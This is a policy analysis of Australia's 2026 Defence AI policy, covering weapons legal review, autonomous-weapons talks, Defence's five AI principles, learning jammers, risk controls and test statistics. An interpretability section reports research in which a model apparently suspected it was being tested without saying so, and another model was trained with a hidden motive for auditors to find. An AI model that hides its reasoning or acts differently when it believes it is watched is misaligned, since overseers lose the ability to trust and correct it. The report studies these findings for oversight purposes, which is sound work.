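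Australia's efforts to get other states to review weapons properly are better evidence that it is distinctive. In 2023 and 2024 it convened expert meetings in Sydney on the legal review of autonomous weapons, and it reported on them to the UN talks in a paper that UNODA lists for August 2024. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a third meeting, held in Geneva in March 2025, where government experts spent the first day presenting their national practice. Australia has also contributed to a UN web portal on legal reviews.

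### Software that recommends targets

Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare. A decision-support system that ranks possible targets may influence who dies more than the choice of bomb does. A strict reader could still conclude that it needs no review because, like a map or a radio, it does no physical damage and leaves the decision to a person.

The Cove cites two scholars on this question. In a 2020 article in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, Klaudia Klonowska argued that states should review AI decision-support systems under Article 36, even though they are not weapons in the ordinary sense, because they can shape decisions about how forces conduct hostilities. Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapons law, has written about AI as a *method* of warfare, which would bring it under Article 36 even if it is not called a weapon.

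Copeland also proposes a "functional approach" that avoids the argument over labels. As the Lieber Institute post describes it, lawyers first ask what a system does and whether international law regulates that function. If it does, they assess whether the system can perform the function within the rules. International law closely regulates targeting and requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, so lawyers would assess software that proposes targets but not software that predicts when a truck needs new brakes. This gives a workable limit and addresses the worry that a broad reading of Article 36 would overwhelm Defence Legal with reviews of software such as spreadsheets. Some cases remain hard, such as a weather model whose forecasts feed into estimates of blast damage.

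Goussac and Liivoja offer a different legal basis for review in Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them. Goussac and Liivoja read this as a duty of due diligence, which a state would breach if it fielded a military AI system without checking that it could use the system lawfully. Unlike Article 36, Common Article 1 is not limited to new weapons or to the period before use. It also binds states outside the Protocol, including the United States. However, the argument depends on a broad reading of one short sentence and does not include a procedure for review.

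*Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, also recommends going beyond Article 36. It proposes building legal checks into the targeting process and into decision-support systems from the design stage onwards.

The Australian policy does not settle the question. Its duty to seek early advice applies to AI "in a weapon system", which arguably excludes a targeting tool that runs on a headquarters computer, even if every missile fired follows the tool's recommendations. The policy's general clause on lawfulness still covers the tool, but it requires personnel to consider the legal obligations that may apply, which is a weaker duty than asking a lawyer about them. Defence could close the gap with one sentence extending the duty to seek advice to any AI that materially informs a decision to use force. The functional approach supports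 that change, and the added burden would be modest because the duty is only to ask for advice.

### Updates and retraining

In a traditional review, lawyers assume that the weapon they examine will stay the same in service, which is reasonable for an artillery shell but not for software. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies increasingly supply military AI as a service, updating and retraining it while armed forces use it. Article 36 applies again once changes make a system "new", but the treaty contains no test for when that happens.

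Sanders and Copeland (2020) argued in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that reviews of such weapons must be iterative and continue throughout the life cycle. The ICRC also regards the duty to review as continuing, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*. In 2026, Copeland published an article on legal reviews across the assurance of military AI in the special issue edited by Assaad and colleagues.

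The Cove's article makes the idea specific by proposing that Defence publish a trigger for a new Article 36 review of a decision-support system whenever its underlying model is updated, retrained or replaced. Replacement can be sudden. The article cites the United States government's break with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, which showed that a military can lose its supplier for reasons unrelated to how well the model works. The Australian policy covers more than the review "at acquisition" that the article describes. It refers to more than one stage and to reviews "as required throughout the technology life cycle". But it sets no trigger, and its list of activities (study, development, acquisition and adoption) does not include use. A project team could therefore argue in good faith that a routine update to a weapon in service requires no advice.

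This example assumes that Defence built the invented vehicle-recognition model, which a supplier retrained for tropical forest, into a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target). The table compares how the 2020 instruction's threshold would apply with how The Cove's proposal would apply if Defence extended it to weapons. The answers are inferences from the wording of each.

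| Change | New review if the weapon is "materially modified"? | New review under The Cove's trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair to the battery gauge | No | No |
| Minor update to the model, with no measurable effect on results | Probably not | Yes |
| Retraining for tropical forest | Probably | Yes |
| Replacement with another company's model | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Unchanged model sent to a new region | No | No |

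The Cove's trigger is easier to apply because anyone can tell whether a model has changed, but it requires more reviews. If a supplier updates a model every fortnight, legal review will either delay the updates or become a formality. The older threshold avoids this, but someone must judge whether a change is material, which is hard to do for a neural network before testing. A small change in training data can unintentionally alter results for one type of vehicle.

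A sensible compromise would be for lawyers to approve the system at the first review within stated limits, such as its permitted types of target and a maximum error rate for civilian vehicles. Engineers would test each update against those limits and return the system to the lawyers if it exceeded them or if Defence wanted to change them. A weapon that continued to learn during operations could exceed a limit between tests, so Defence would have to lock the model before deployment or have strong evidence that its learning stayed within the approved limits.

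The compromise still takes time and staff. The Lieber Institute post reports that states are under pressure to speed up procurement, and warns that they must plan carefully where reviews fit into a faster process. The policy allows Defence to do this, since lawyers can advise at the start which later stages need a review.

### Performance away from the test range

In the last row of the table, the munition's software has not changed, so neither trigger applies, but a model trained over dry, open country may perform much worse over a crowded port. Goussac and Liivoja call such systems brittle, meaning that their performance can degrade when conditions differ from those in their training data. They add that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that the model misclassifies certain targets, in a way that ordinary testing would not reveal. Weather also affects a shell's accuracy, but engineers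 understand the physics well enough to predict by how much. They often cannot explain why a neural network gave a particular answer, so good results in one place are weaker evidence of how it will perform in another.

A legal reviewer has to foresee a weapon's effects in its normal or expected use. If those effects depend heavily on location, a single finding that the weapon is lawful means little. Goussac and Liivoja conclude that a robust review should identify the conditions under which a system can be used lawfully. Sanders and Copeland had similarly argued that a review should cover different operating environments, and that a state may have to restrict a weapon's use where it cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably. Buchan (2026), in the *Saint Louis University Law Journal*, argues that Article 36 reviews, properly interpreted, can inform commanders how to use complex technologies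 such as AI lawfully.

On this view, the review partly serves as instructions for using the weapon. For the munition, it might permit attacks on armoured vehicles in open country and forbid use near towns until Defence has tested the model there. The restriction is only useful if the people who launch the weapon know about it. The Accountable Officer's handover records and user training could partly inform them, but the policy does not expressly require either to include the conditions set by an Article 36 review. A unit could therefore receive a weapon with an accurate technical manual and never see the legal restriction.

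Defence also needs enough information to set sensible conditions on use. The supplier may be the only party with detailed results from different environments. Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability, security classification and a shortage of technical expertise among the obstacles to getting those results. The state remains responsible for the review even if a company withholds the data. The safest course for Defence Legal is then to approve use only in the circumstances for which it has evidence, which also gives the supplier a commercial reason to provide more data.

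### Why so much rests on national review

During the drafting of Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons. According to the Lieber Institute post, the idea won little support. Article 36 left each state to assess its own new weapons. Government experts had already discussed the "automation of the battlefield".

Military AI still has no inspection regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Goussac and Liivoja therefore regard national reviews as the main way for states to show that their systems can be used lawfully. They think a state can build some confidence by explaining when it reviews systems and against which standards, even if it keeps the results secret. This gives only modest assurance, because the government that decides whether a weapon is lawful is also the one that wants it, and an outsider who knows the procedure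 still cannot tell whether the lawyers had good test data or whether anyone listened to them.

Even a perfect national review would only apply existing law, so it could not determine how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI all states should give up. For this reason, some campaigners have long been wary of the emphasis on reviews. Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit named after the treaty provision, reported that civil society groups and a small number of states doubted whether improving national reviews was the best way to deal with autonomous weapons. By then, only six states had outlined their review procedures in the talks on those weapons.

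### The talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. At the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST, major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs the technology.

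The conference instead gave the Convention's group of governmental experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of such rules during the conference, although JURIST describes the count as including states that are merely open to negotiating a binding instrument.

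Australia has long preferred legal reviews to a ban. The Australian Mission in Geneva's statement to the expert group, *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017), called a sweeping prohibition premature. It recognised that autonomous weapons carry risks, and singled out Article 36 as particularly important for keeping them lawful. A year later, the Mission's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* defended this position on the grounds that states had no agreed definition of the weapons and no broad understanding of the technology or its likely uses. It added that armed forces would not want uncontrolled or unpredictable systems anyway, because such systems have no military utility. The argument about definitions had some merit, and a later Australian Parliament committee chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, still recorded that no definition had international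 agreement. The argument about utility is weaker, because a force that is losing a war may accept a great deal of unpredictability.

In 2019 Australia gave the expert group a paper on a "system of control". Opinio Juris' *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024) examines this as a possible link between broad principles and standards that engineers can measure. Australia's 2025 submission retains the idea and describes layers of technical, legal and doctrinal measures. Australia has been more reluctant to adopt "meaningful human control", the standard that many treaty supporters favour. An article in The Cove notes that Australia did not join the 42 states that issued a joint statement for that standard in September 2025. The article describes Australia's position as permissive in form and aligned with its AUKUS partners, and cites papers that Australia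 co-sponsored with the United States and the United Kingdom.

Australia wants the talks to continue under the Convention. In a paper submitted in November, the Australian government (2025) described the Convention as equipped to deal with new weapons technologies and supported the work of the expert group. It had also treated the Convention as the proper forum for autonomous weapons in its submission three months earlier. Supporting the forum does not commit Australia to a binding result. In 2018 it objected that a ban was premature "at this stage", so it could change its position once the experts have a text that includes a definition.

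If the experts produce a binding protocol and Australia joins it, Article 36 will require the lawyers to apply it, and a weapon that breaches it will fail its review. If the experts produce a non-binding framework instead, Defence would have to write the new standards into its policy if it wanted reviewers to use them.

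## The five principles an AI system must meet

A weapon that passes legal review, or an office program that breaks no law, can still breach the policy if it fails one of Defence's five principles. Each principle is a single sentence that has to apply to missiles as well as rostering software. The Department of Defence drew on the civilian AI policy and the government's 2019 AI ethics framework to write them.

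Some Defence researchers had earlier avoided writing a list of this kind. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan et al., 2020) reports on a three-day workshop in Canberra of 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants noted that existing ethical principles could contradict each other and needed a clear method to be effective, so the organisers produced questions, a checklist and a risk matrix. Defence's 2026 policy does not rank its principles or set out what to do when two of them conflict, for example when the most reliable model is also the hardest to explain.

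### Accountable

Defence personnel must exercise "informed judgement and care" at every stage of an AI system's life cycle, and an identifiable official must answer for every outcome. The first requirement sets a standard of conduct for everyone other than Accountable Officers, from the researcher who selects training images to the clerk who pastes a chatbot's summary into a briefing. The second repeats the rule on Accountable Officers.

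The hardest requirement to meet is that judgement be "informed". A clerk who does not know that chatbots invent facts cannot exercise informed judgement about a chatbot's summary, so Defence has to make sure the clerk knows this. Good evidence of compliance would be training records, written reasons for accepting a disappointing test result, and examples of outputs that users rejected. Several hundred approvals in a row could mean that the system is excellent or that the user has stopped reading its outputs.

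### Bias and harm mitigation

Designers must build AI so that people can detect, correct and mitigate "unintended bias and unintentional harm, where it can be reasonably anticipated". A biased system can meet this requirement if people can find and fix its biases.

Defence needs the word "unintended" because weapons are meant to do harm and engineers sometimes bias a system on purpose. They might set a missile-warning sensor to tolerate false alarms because missing a real missile is much worse. But the word also excludes from the principle biases that someone chose and should not have. If a team set a surveillance tool to treat every young man near a base as suspicious, the bias would be intended, so this principle would not cover it. The team would have to look to the law and the human-centric principle instead.

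It is also unclear whether "unintentional harm" includes harm that a commander foresees but does not want, such as civilian deaths near a military target. International humanitarian law already covers that case by prohibiting attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" means that designers are not blamed for freak failures. The test is objective, so a team that never looked for problems cannot excuse itself by saying they were unexpected. For example, the supplier that retrained the hypothetical vehicle-recognition tool for tropical forest should have expected it to make new errors there. The test also gets stricter with experience, because once one unit reports a fault, other units that receive the report can anticipate it.

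The best evidence of compliance is the error rate for each relevant group or type of object. The vehicle tool would need error rates by vehicle type, terrain and light, and recruitment software would need them by sex, age and ethnicity. A tool that identifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly on average could still get half of the fuel tankers wrong if tankers are rare. Defence would also need to show that a user's error report can lead to a corrected model.

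### Explainable

The explainability principle requires a technology's function, and the "relationship between inputs and outputs", to be "traceable". It also requires the technology to "meaningfully accommodate human-machine interactions", which presumably means that people can question, correct or stop it. Defence could show this through trials in which users have to notice wrong outputs and respond to them.

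The word "traceable" in the first part could mean either that Defence must keep records of the data, model version and settings that produced an output, or that it must be able to explain why the model produced that output.

Suppose the vehicle tool marks a civilian lorry as military. Good records would include the video frame, the model version, the training images, the model's confidence score and the analyst's response. An inquiry could then run the same frame through the same model to see whether the error recurs, and check whether the unit was using the version that Defence had tested. But the records would not show whether the lorry's canvas cover, its colour or the shadows of the trees caused the error. That requires an explanation of how the model classified the lorry, and engineers who lack one may retrain the model without removing the fault.

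The principle's title supports the more demanding reading, since people normally expect an explanation to include reasons. So does the phrase "relationship between inputs and outputs", because a log records only which output followed which input.

The case for the records reading is stronger. People usually trace things through records, as when an airline traces a faulty part to its factory. Defence also wrote the policy partly to implement the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which calls on states to use data sources, design procedures and documentation that their defence personnel can audit. The declaration also calls for users to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, but not the reasons behind each output. Finally, the policy expressly covers frontier models, which Defence would have had little reason to include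 if it meant to set a standard that none of them could meet.

The 2019 workshop's terminology is less helpful. Devitt and colleagues listed explainability and accountability under traceability, which they treated as the broader idea. The policy reverses this by making traceability the test of whether a system is explainable.

Engineers can also learn something about why a model gave an answer without looking inside it. They can edit the lorry's canvas cover out of the image, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Such tests are incomplete because nobody can try every change, but they work even when a supplier keeps the model's internals secret. Defence could reasonably require these tests for a high-risk system, in addition to the records.

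### How well researchers could explain AI models in late 2026

Engineers can already trace any output of a neural network in a literal sense, because a computer can record each of the known calculations that produce it. But the record consists of billions of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, long tried to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable components. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had moved away from that goal. A full explanation had proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision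 for Interpretability*.

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is becoming a worse guide to how they reach their answers. This is a problem because Defence might file that text as the explanation. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

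Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a language model. The first copy reads a passage and produces "activations", the lists of numbers that the model computes between input and output. The second turns an activation into a written explanation. The third tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the theory that an explanation good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of what it represents.

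The method has found things that the models did not write down. In one test, researchers checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16 per cent of cases, the explanations showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the method, compared with less than 3 per cent without it.

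The explanations can also be wrong, and sometimes include details that were not in the text the model read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful to what the model is doing. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and checks them by other means. It uses similar tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

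Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are more optimistic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most individual neurons in large models are understandable. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In an older image-recognition network with an improved design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

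Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds up, it will help Defence most with image classifiers such as the vehicle tool. But even an engineer who knows what each neuron responds to still has to work out how large numbers of them combined to produce a particular wrong answer.

Anthropic's text method starts from copies of the model under study, so it suits models that can write, not a radar classifier. Suppliers of commercial frontier models also often withhold the access needed to look inside them. Anthropic has released the method's code and trained versions for several open models, so Defence could try it on those. For now, a general rule that Defence must explain why each output occurred would exclude most of the advanced models that the policy covers.

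### Human-centric

Defence must consider all AI in light of its "planned, likely and potential impact on humans at all levels of involvement". This is the broadest of the five principles and probably the weakest. It covers effects that are only possible, whereas the bias principle covers only those that people can reasonably anticipate. But it requires Defence only to consider these effects. A team could identify a serious effect on civilians, discuss it carefully and change nothing without breaching this principle. The full wording sets no limit on the use of AI, although Defence's summary of the principles describes that use as "bounded by consideration of impacts on humans".

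The phrase "at all levels of involvement" is vague too. The sensible reading includes the people who operate a system, those who depend on it, and those it affects without their knowledge. For the vehicle tool, these would be the analyst who watches the screen for ten hours, the soldiers who rely on the analyst, and the lorry driver.

Defence's principle does not require a particular document, but the most obvious evidence of compliance would be an impact assessment like the one civilian agencies must complete. It should predate the decision to deploy, identify the groups affected and record what the team changed as a result. If assessments never lead to changes in any project, that would suggest they have become a formality.

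### Reliable and secure

AI must "perform reliably against well-defined use cases, with resilience to change or interference", and Defence must plan for failure. A designer therefore has to write down what the system is for, test it for that purpose, and decide what will happen when it breaks or an enemy tampers with it. Evidence of compliance would be a written use case, test results that match it and a rehearsed fallback, such as analysts who can still identify vehicles by eye.

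The qualifier "well-defined" is useful because no system is reliable at everything. It also gives project teams a reason to define a system's use narrowly, since that makes the principle easier to meet. A vehicle tool that Defence has tested only in daylight on dry, open country can comply with the principle for those conditions, so users need to know how the use was defined as well as the test score.

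General-purpose models are harder to fit into this principle. "Answering staff questions" is not a well-defined use case, so Defence would have to approve a chatbot for individual tasks, such as summarising unclassified reports. The principle's text also does not expressly mention keeping information secret, despite its title. A chatbot could resist interference and perform its task well while sending sensitive material to an outside company. Defence would have to rely on its ordinary security rules to prevent that.

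### Electronic-warfare systems that learn in the field

The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), carried a detailed objection to the explainability and accountability principles on 6 May 2026. The objection concerns "cognitive" electronic warfare. A traditional jammer compares the signals it receives with a library of known threats and gives a programmed response. A cognitive jammer chooses its own response, even to signals it has not received before, and improves with each encounter. Its models may change hourly, while traditional systems commonly receive quarterly updates.

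The article discloses that its author works for a company that develops such systems. The company could benefit from looser rules, but the military need is real. At a 2025 exercise in Estonia, about ten operators with cheap drones put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. The article argues that cognitive systems could have disrupted the drones' control links, but that NATO's forces either lacked them or had inadequate ones.

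The author's first main criticism is that nobody can trace inputs to outputs in a system that keeps learning, since even the leading AI companies cannot do so through the billions or trillions of parameters in their models. The second is that officials held personally accountable for behaviour they cannot fully predict will rationally avoid fielding such systems. The author accepts strict traceability for AI that helps kill people but considers it wrong for unarmed systems such as jammers.

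The first criticism depends on the demanding reading of "traceable". If the word refers to records, a cognitive jammer can comply by logging the signals it receives and its responses, and by saving copies of its model as it changes. Given the starting model, the learning rule and a complete log, engineers could in principle rebuild the model as it stood at any moment. The logs could be very large, and an enemy might destroy or capture the jammer before anyone retrieves them, but these are engineering problems and do not make the standard unachievable.

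A system that learns can also be less opaque than a frontier model. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a radio that learns to evade a jammer by adjusting settings such as its power, modulation and channel, and is rewarded for how much data it gets through. For simpler cases, the radio uses Q-learning, which in its basic form keeps a table of how well each choice should work in each situation. An engineer can use the table to look up why the radio changed channel. For more complicated cases, the radio uses a neural network, which is much harder to interpret. Defence could prefer the simpler method wherever it performs well enough.

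The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* also expressly allows for "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI. Under the declaration, states should make sure, for instance through monitoring, that learning has not degraded critical safety features. Defence is therefore unlikely to have implemented this pledge by banning such systems.

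The policy's rule on proportionate controls also helps, because it means Defence does not have to test and supervise a jammer as it would a missile. The Strategist's article itself calls this approach "the right foundation". But proportionality applies to control measures, and the explainability principle is a separate requirement with no exception for low risk. Defence could require less detailed records for a low-risk system, but if "traceable" meant a full account of the model's reasons, proportionality alone would not exempt a jammer that could not provide one.

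The second criticism, about deterrence, is harder to answer. According to the article, the policy bases accountability on "reasonably anticipated impacts". Defence uses that phrase only for the Accountable Officer's duty to monitor bias and harm, and accountability for outcomes has no such limit. An official would therefore have to answer for something that a jammer learned to do overnight. Answering for an outcome is different from being punished for it, and the policy makes officials "specifically" accountable, where the article says "personally". Still, the risk to their career may deter a cautious official.

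The author proposes that accountability should depend on how rigorously Defence tested the system and how it organised human supervision. The author compares this to the way the law judges soldiers, on whether they acted reasonably and not on results they could not have foreseen. This is a fair standard for blame, and the policy's phrase "informed judgement and care" is close to it. But it should not replace accountability for outcomes, because then nobody would have to explain the harm done by a well-tested jammer. Defence could keep the official answerable for the result and state that it will judge their conduct by the quality of the testing and supervision. That would remove much of the deterrent without changing the principle.

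Defence would still have to test a jammer whose behaviour may change after the test. It could set fixed limits on the jammer's frequencies, power, area and operating time, keep those limits outside the part that learns, and test them. The use case would then be well defined even though the enemy's signals are not. The reliability principle may even favour a learning jammer, because the principle requires resilience to change and a jammer with a fixed library of signals can fail when the enemy adopts a new one.

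These limits matter because jamming can hurt people who have nothing to do with the fighting. The article describes the effect on a drone's control link as reversible, and acknowledges that a jammer can disrupt civilian communications. The signal returns when the jamming stops, but a call for an ambulance may already have failed. A drone that loses its link may also crash into a house. If a jammer learns by experimenting, its most effective response could interfere with an emergency channel. Engineers can block emergency frequencies in advance and test the block, even if they cannot explain anything else the jammer has learned.

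## Risk controls and testing

The policy defines a control measure as a policy, process, training requirement or test that reduces the risk of using AI. Fixed limits on a learning jammer are one example. The policy's third requirement is that these measures be proportionate to the "likely and potential consequences" of the technology, including unintended ones. Defence wants them at every stage of the life cycle, and in layers, so that a trained user can catch an error that testing missed. The idea is sound, but the policy sets no risk levels, gives no criteria for assigning them and does not say who should do so, so a project team cannot tell from it how much control a given system needs.

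### The controls that Defence lists

The first control is test and evaluation, the trials and analysis that establish whether a system performs as required. The policy asks for this to be "robust" but does not elaborate. The Australian Department of Defence's 2021 *Defence Test and Evaluation Strategy*, which covers testing in general, is more exact. Under that strategy, testing supports an objective assessment "with known confidence" and confirms whether a risk stays within acceptable boundaries. Someone therefore has to choose a confidence level and a risk boundary for each AI system, because the AI policy does not set them.

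Testing also differs from certification. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Development Strategy Annex A* (2026) defines certification as the formal determination that a system meets specified standards, and treats test results as evidence for it. The AI policy requires testing and "ongoing assurance" but does not mention certification. A team could therefore test a model thoroughly, get a mediocre result and still go ahead once the Accountable Officer accepted the risk, unless another Defence rule prevented it.

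Defence also requires reviews after incidents but doesn't define an incident, whereas the civilian AI policy does so in an appendix (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). Suppose the vehicle-recognition tool from the earlier examples marks a civilian lorry as military, and the analyst corrects it before anyone acts. Defence should review such near misses because they are probably far more common than accidents, and it can learn from them without anyone getting hurt. Its requirement for "appropriate reporting and oversight" is as vague as its requirement for reviews.

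The last listed control is a clear chain of custody, a term from criminal evidence for the record of who held an item and when. For software, the record should show which version each unit has, who changed it and whether it matches the version Defence tested. Models can change before they enter service. A model that passed on a large server may do worse once it is compressed or converted to run on a drone's small processor, and the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to consider the effects of such changes. Defence requires the chain only "within Defence", so it need not cover the supplier's training data.

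### What proportionality needs

To match controls to risk, an organisation needs a scale of risk, criteria for placing each system on that scale, someone with authority to decide, and specific controls for each level.

Civilian departments have most of these controls. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool*, an assessing officer rates the inherent risks of a proposed use as low, medium or high, and an approving officer must agree. If every rating is low, the assessment can end after four sections, with plans for monitoring. If any rating is medium or high, eight more sections follow. The agency must formally revalidate the assessment if the AI's scope, usage or operation changes materially. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement the requirement.

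An earlier civilian scheme rated risk by combining likelihood with consequence. Brookes reported in 2024 that its "high risk" band ranged from almost certain moderate consequences to severe consequences that were unlikely but not rare.

Defence may borrow from the civilian rules, but their risk-rating tool would need changes before it suited weapons. The tool would rate almost any weapon as high risk, so a jammer and a missile would get the same rating. Defence needs a scale that distinguishes between levels of high risk.

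Defence also needs to specify who rates a system's risks and whether some are too serious for the Accountable Officer to accept alone. The policy requires that officer to accept the risks but does not address either question. The officer may also be under pressure to deliver the system on time, which is a reason to rate the risks low. Requiring a second official to approve the rating, and someone more senior to accept the highest risks, would reduce this problem and take few extra resources.

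Publishing such details could help an enemy, who would move in heavy rain after learning that Defence had accepted a high error rate in those conditions. This justifies keeping the pass marks for particular systems secret, but it is a weak reason to withhold the number of risk levels or the rank of the person who approves each one. Defence may well have an internal risk scale, but its public web page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the policy as its only resource.

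*Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, proposes a simpler division between office and battlefield AI. It recommends governing them separately, or at least treating them differently within a shared framework, because office applications are unlikely to cause injury or death directly. The 2026 policy uses one framework, so any distinction between them depends on the proportionality rule. The article's division is hard to apply because much military software falls between the two categories.

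### Two invented tools

Suppose the army uses an AI tool to schedule truck maintenance. The tool uses mileage, fault codes and workshop records to recommend when to replace each truck's brakes. A second tool, the vehicle-recognition model, now proposes targets to an analyst. The table's two middle columns give plausible answers, and only the last column comes from the policy.

| Question | Maintenance tool | Target-recognition tool | What the policy settles |
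|---|---|---|---|
| Must Defence test it? | Yes | Yes | The duty to test |
| How many trials, and what pass mark? | Perhaps three months alongside the old schedule | Perhaps thousands of trials across several terrains | Nothing |
| Should someone outside the project test it? | Probably not worth the cost | Yes | Nothing |
| How much training do users need? | A few hours | Long practice at spotting wrong outputs | Training must match the risk |
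| Which errors call for a review? | A brake failure that the tool missed | Any civilian vehicle marked as military | A duty to review incidents, which it leaves undefined |
| Who accepts the risk? | The Accountable Officer | The Accountable Officer | The role, but not how senior its holder must be |

An error by the first tool, which most people would call low risk, would probably waste an hour in the workshop but could cause the brakes to fail on a truck full of soldiers. The policy mentions both likely and potential consequences without explaining how to weigh them, so one team could reasonably choose light controls and another heavy ones. Under the earlier civilian scheme, the choice would depend on whether a fatal crash was "unlikely" or "rare". That is still a judgement, but the army could inform it with records of past brake failures and of how often mechanics catch worn brakes at routine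 inspections.

The second tool's risk is easier to rate because an error could kill civilians, and nobody could call such errors rare before testing. The same AI model would carry little risk if a training school used it to sort old footage. The choice of control model would also differ.

### Why military AI is hard to test

In traditional testing, engineers list the conditions a system will meet and the correct response to each. Devitt and colleagues reported that this list is intractably large for AI. Ten types of vehicle, ten kinds of terrain, ten weather conditions and ten camera angles make 10,000 combinations, and vehicles partly hidden by trees add more.

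A single pass in one of those conditions may not prove much either. Young (2024) pointed out in *Testing Military Systems enabled by Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that an AI system's response may vary across successive trials. Young, a group captain in Defence's Force Integration Division, told a conference that testers still had to develop methods to establish acceptable confidence in such systems.

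Realistic data is scarce. The Army Research Centre article cites critics who think that large enough operational datasets often do not exist, and adds that secrecy rules limit what militaries can share with industry. It also reports that the Australian Army has limited capacity to produce representative data on land operations. Test teams can easily photograph their own side's vehicles, but it is much harder to get images of enemy vehicles under fire.

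Land is the hardest environment for AI, according to the same article, because terrain varies so much and civilians live there. Ground robots struggle to perceive ditches, holes and puddles. People also act in more varied ways than a fighter jet, which can do little except fly and shoot. A person can run, lie down, pretend to surrender or make a gesture that only locals understand. An AI system may confuse a civilian throwing a ball with a soldier throwing a grenade. The article recommends that the army invest in testing and simulating a wide range of human behaviour. This would help, but people will still act in ways that testers did not anticipate.

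The enemy also adapts. Devitt and colleagues noted that deep-learning systems make errors even under ideal conditions and that an adversary can design images or interference to cause more. Participants at their workshop therefore wanted tests under significant adversarial pressure. The average error rate across ordinary lorries is a poor guide to how the tool will perform against an enemy looking for a disguise that works. A team that plays the enemy and tries to fool the tool gives better evidence, though it can only find the tricks it thinks of.

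General-purpose models are harder still to test because nobody can list all their uses. A chatbot's good score on translating letters is weak evidence of how well it plans a convoy. The US manual on operational testing expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, so it does not help Australia test chatbots or a jammer that learns by reinforcement in the field. The Pentagon plans to update the manual when test procedures for these technologies mature. Some models may also detect that they are being tested, as Anthropic's coding trial of Claude suggested.

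### How many trials are enough

Suppose Defence wants to show that the vehicle tool mistakes civilian lorries for military ones less than 1 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the tool would get each trial right with probability 0.99, and it would get *n* independent trials right with probability 0.99^*n*. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence need the smallest *n* that brings this figure below 0.05:

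*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Testers need 299 trials without a failure. A tool that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.05004 probability of passing 298 trials in a row and a 0.04954 probability of passing 299, so a tool with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the 299-trial test less than one time in twenty.

Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes many more trials, roughly three divided by the rate if there are no failures. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and 0.01 per cent takes 29,956. To support the 1 per cent claim, testers need 473 trials if one fails and 628 if two fail. They should set the test plan in advance, because a team that keeps testing after each failure until the figures look good has less than 95 per cent confidence.

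The test can also fail good systems. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the maximum Defence asked for, would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. Defence therefore has reason to plan longer tests that allow a few failures.

The trials must also be independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second gives 300 pictures of one lorry, but these amount to little more than one trial. The mix of conditions also matters. If 30 of the 299 trials took place in forest, completing those 30 without a failure would show only that the failure rate in forest was below about 9.5 per cent.

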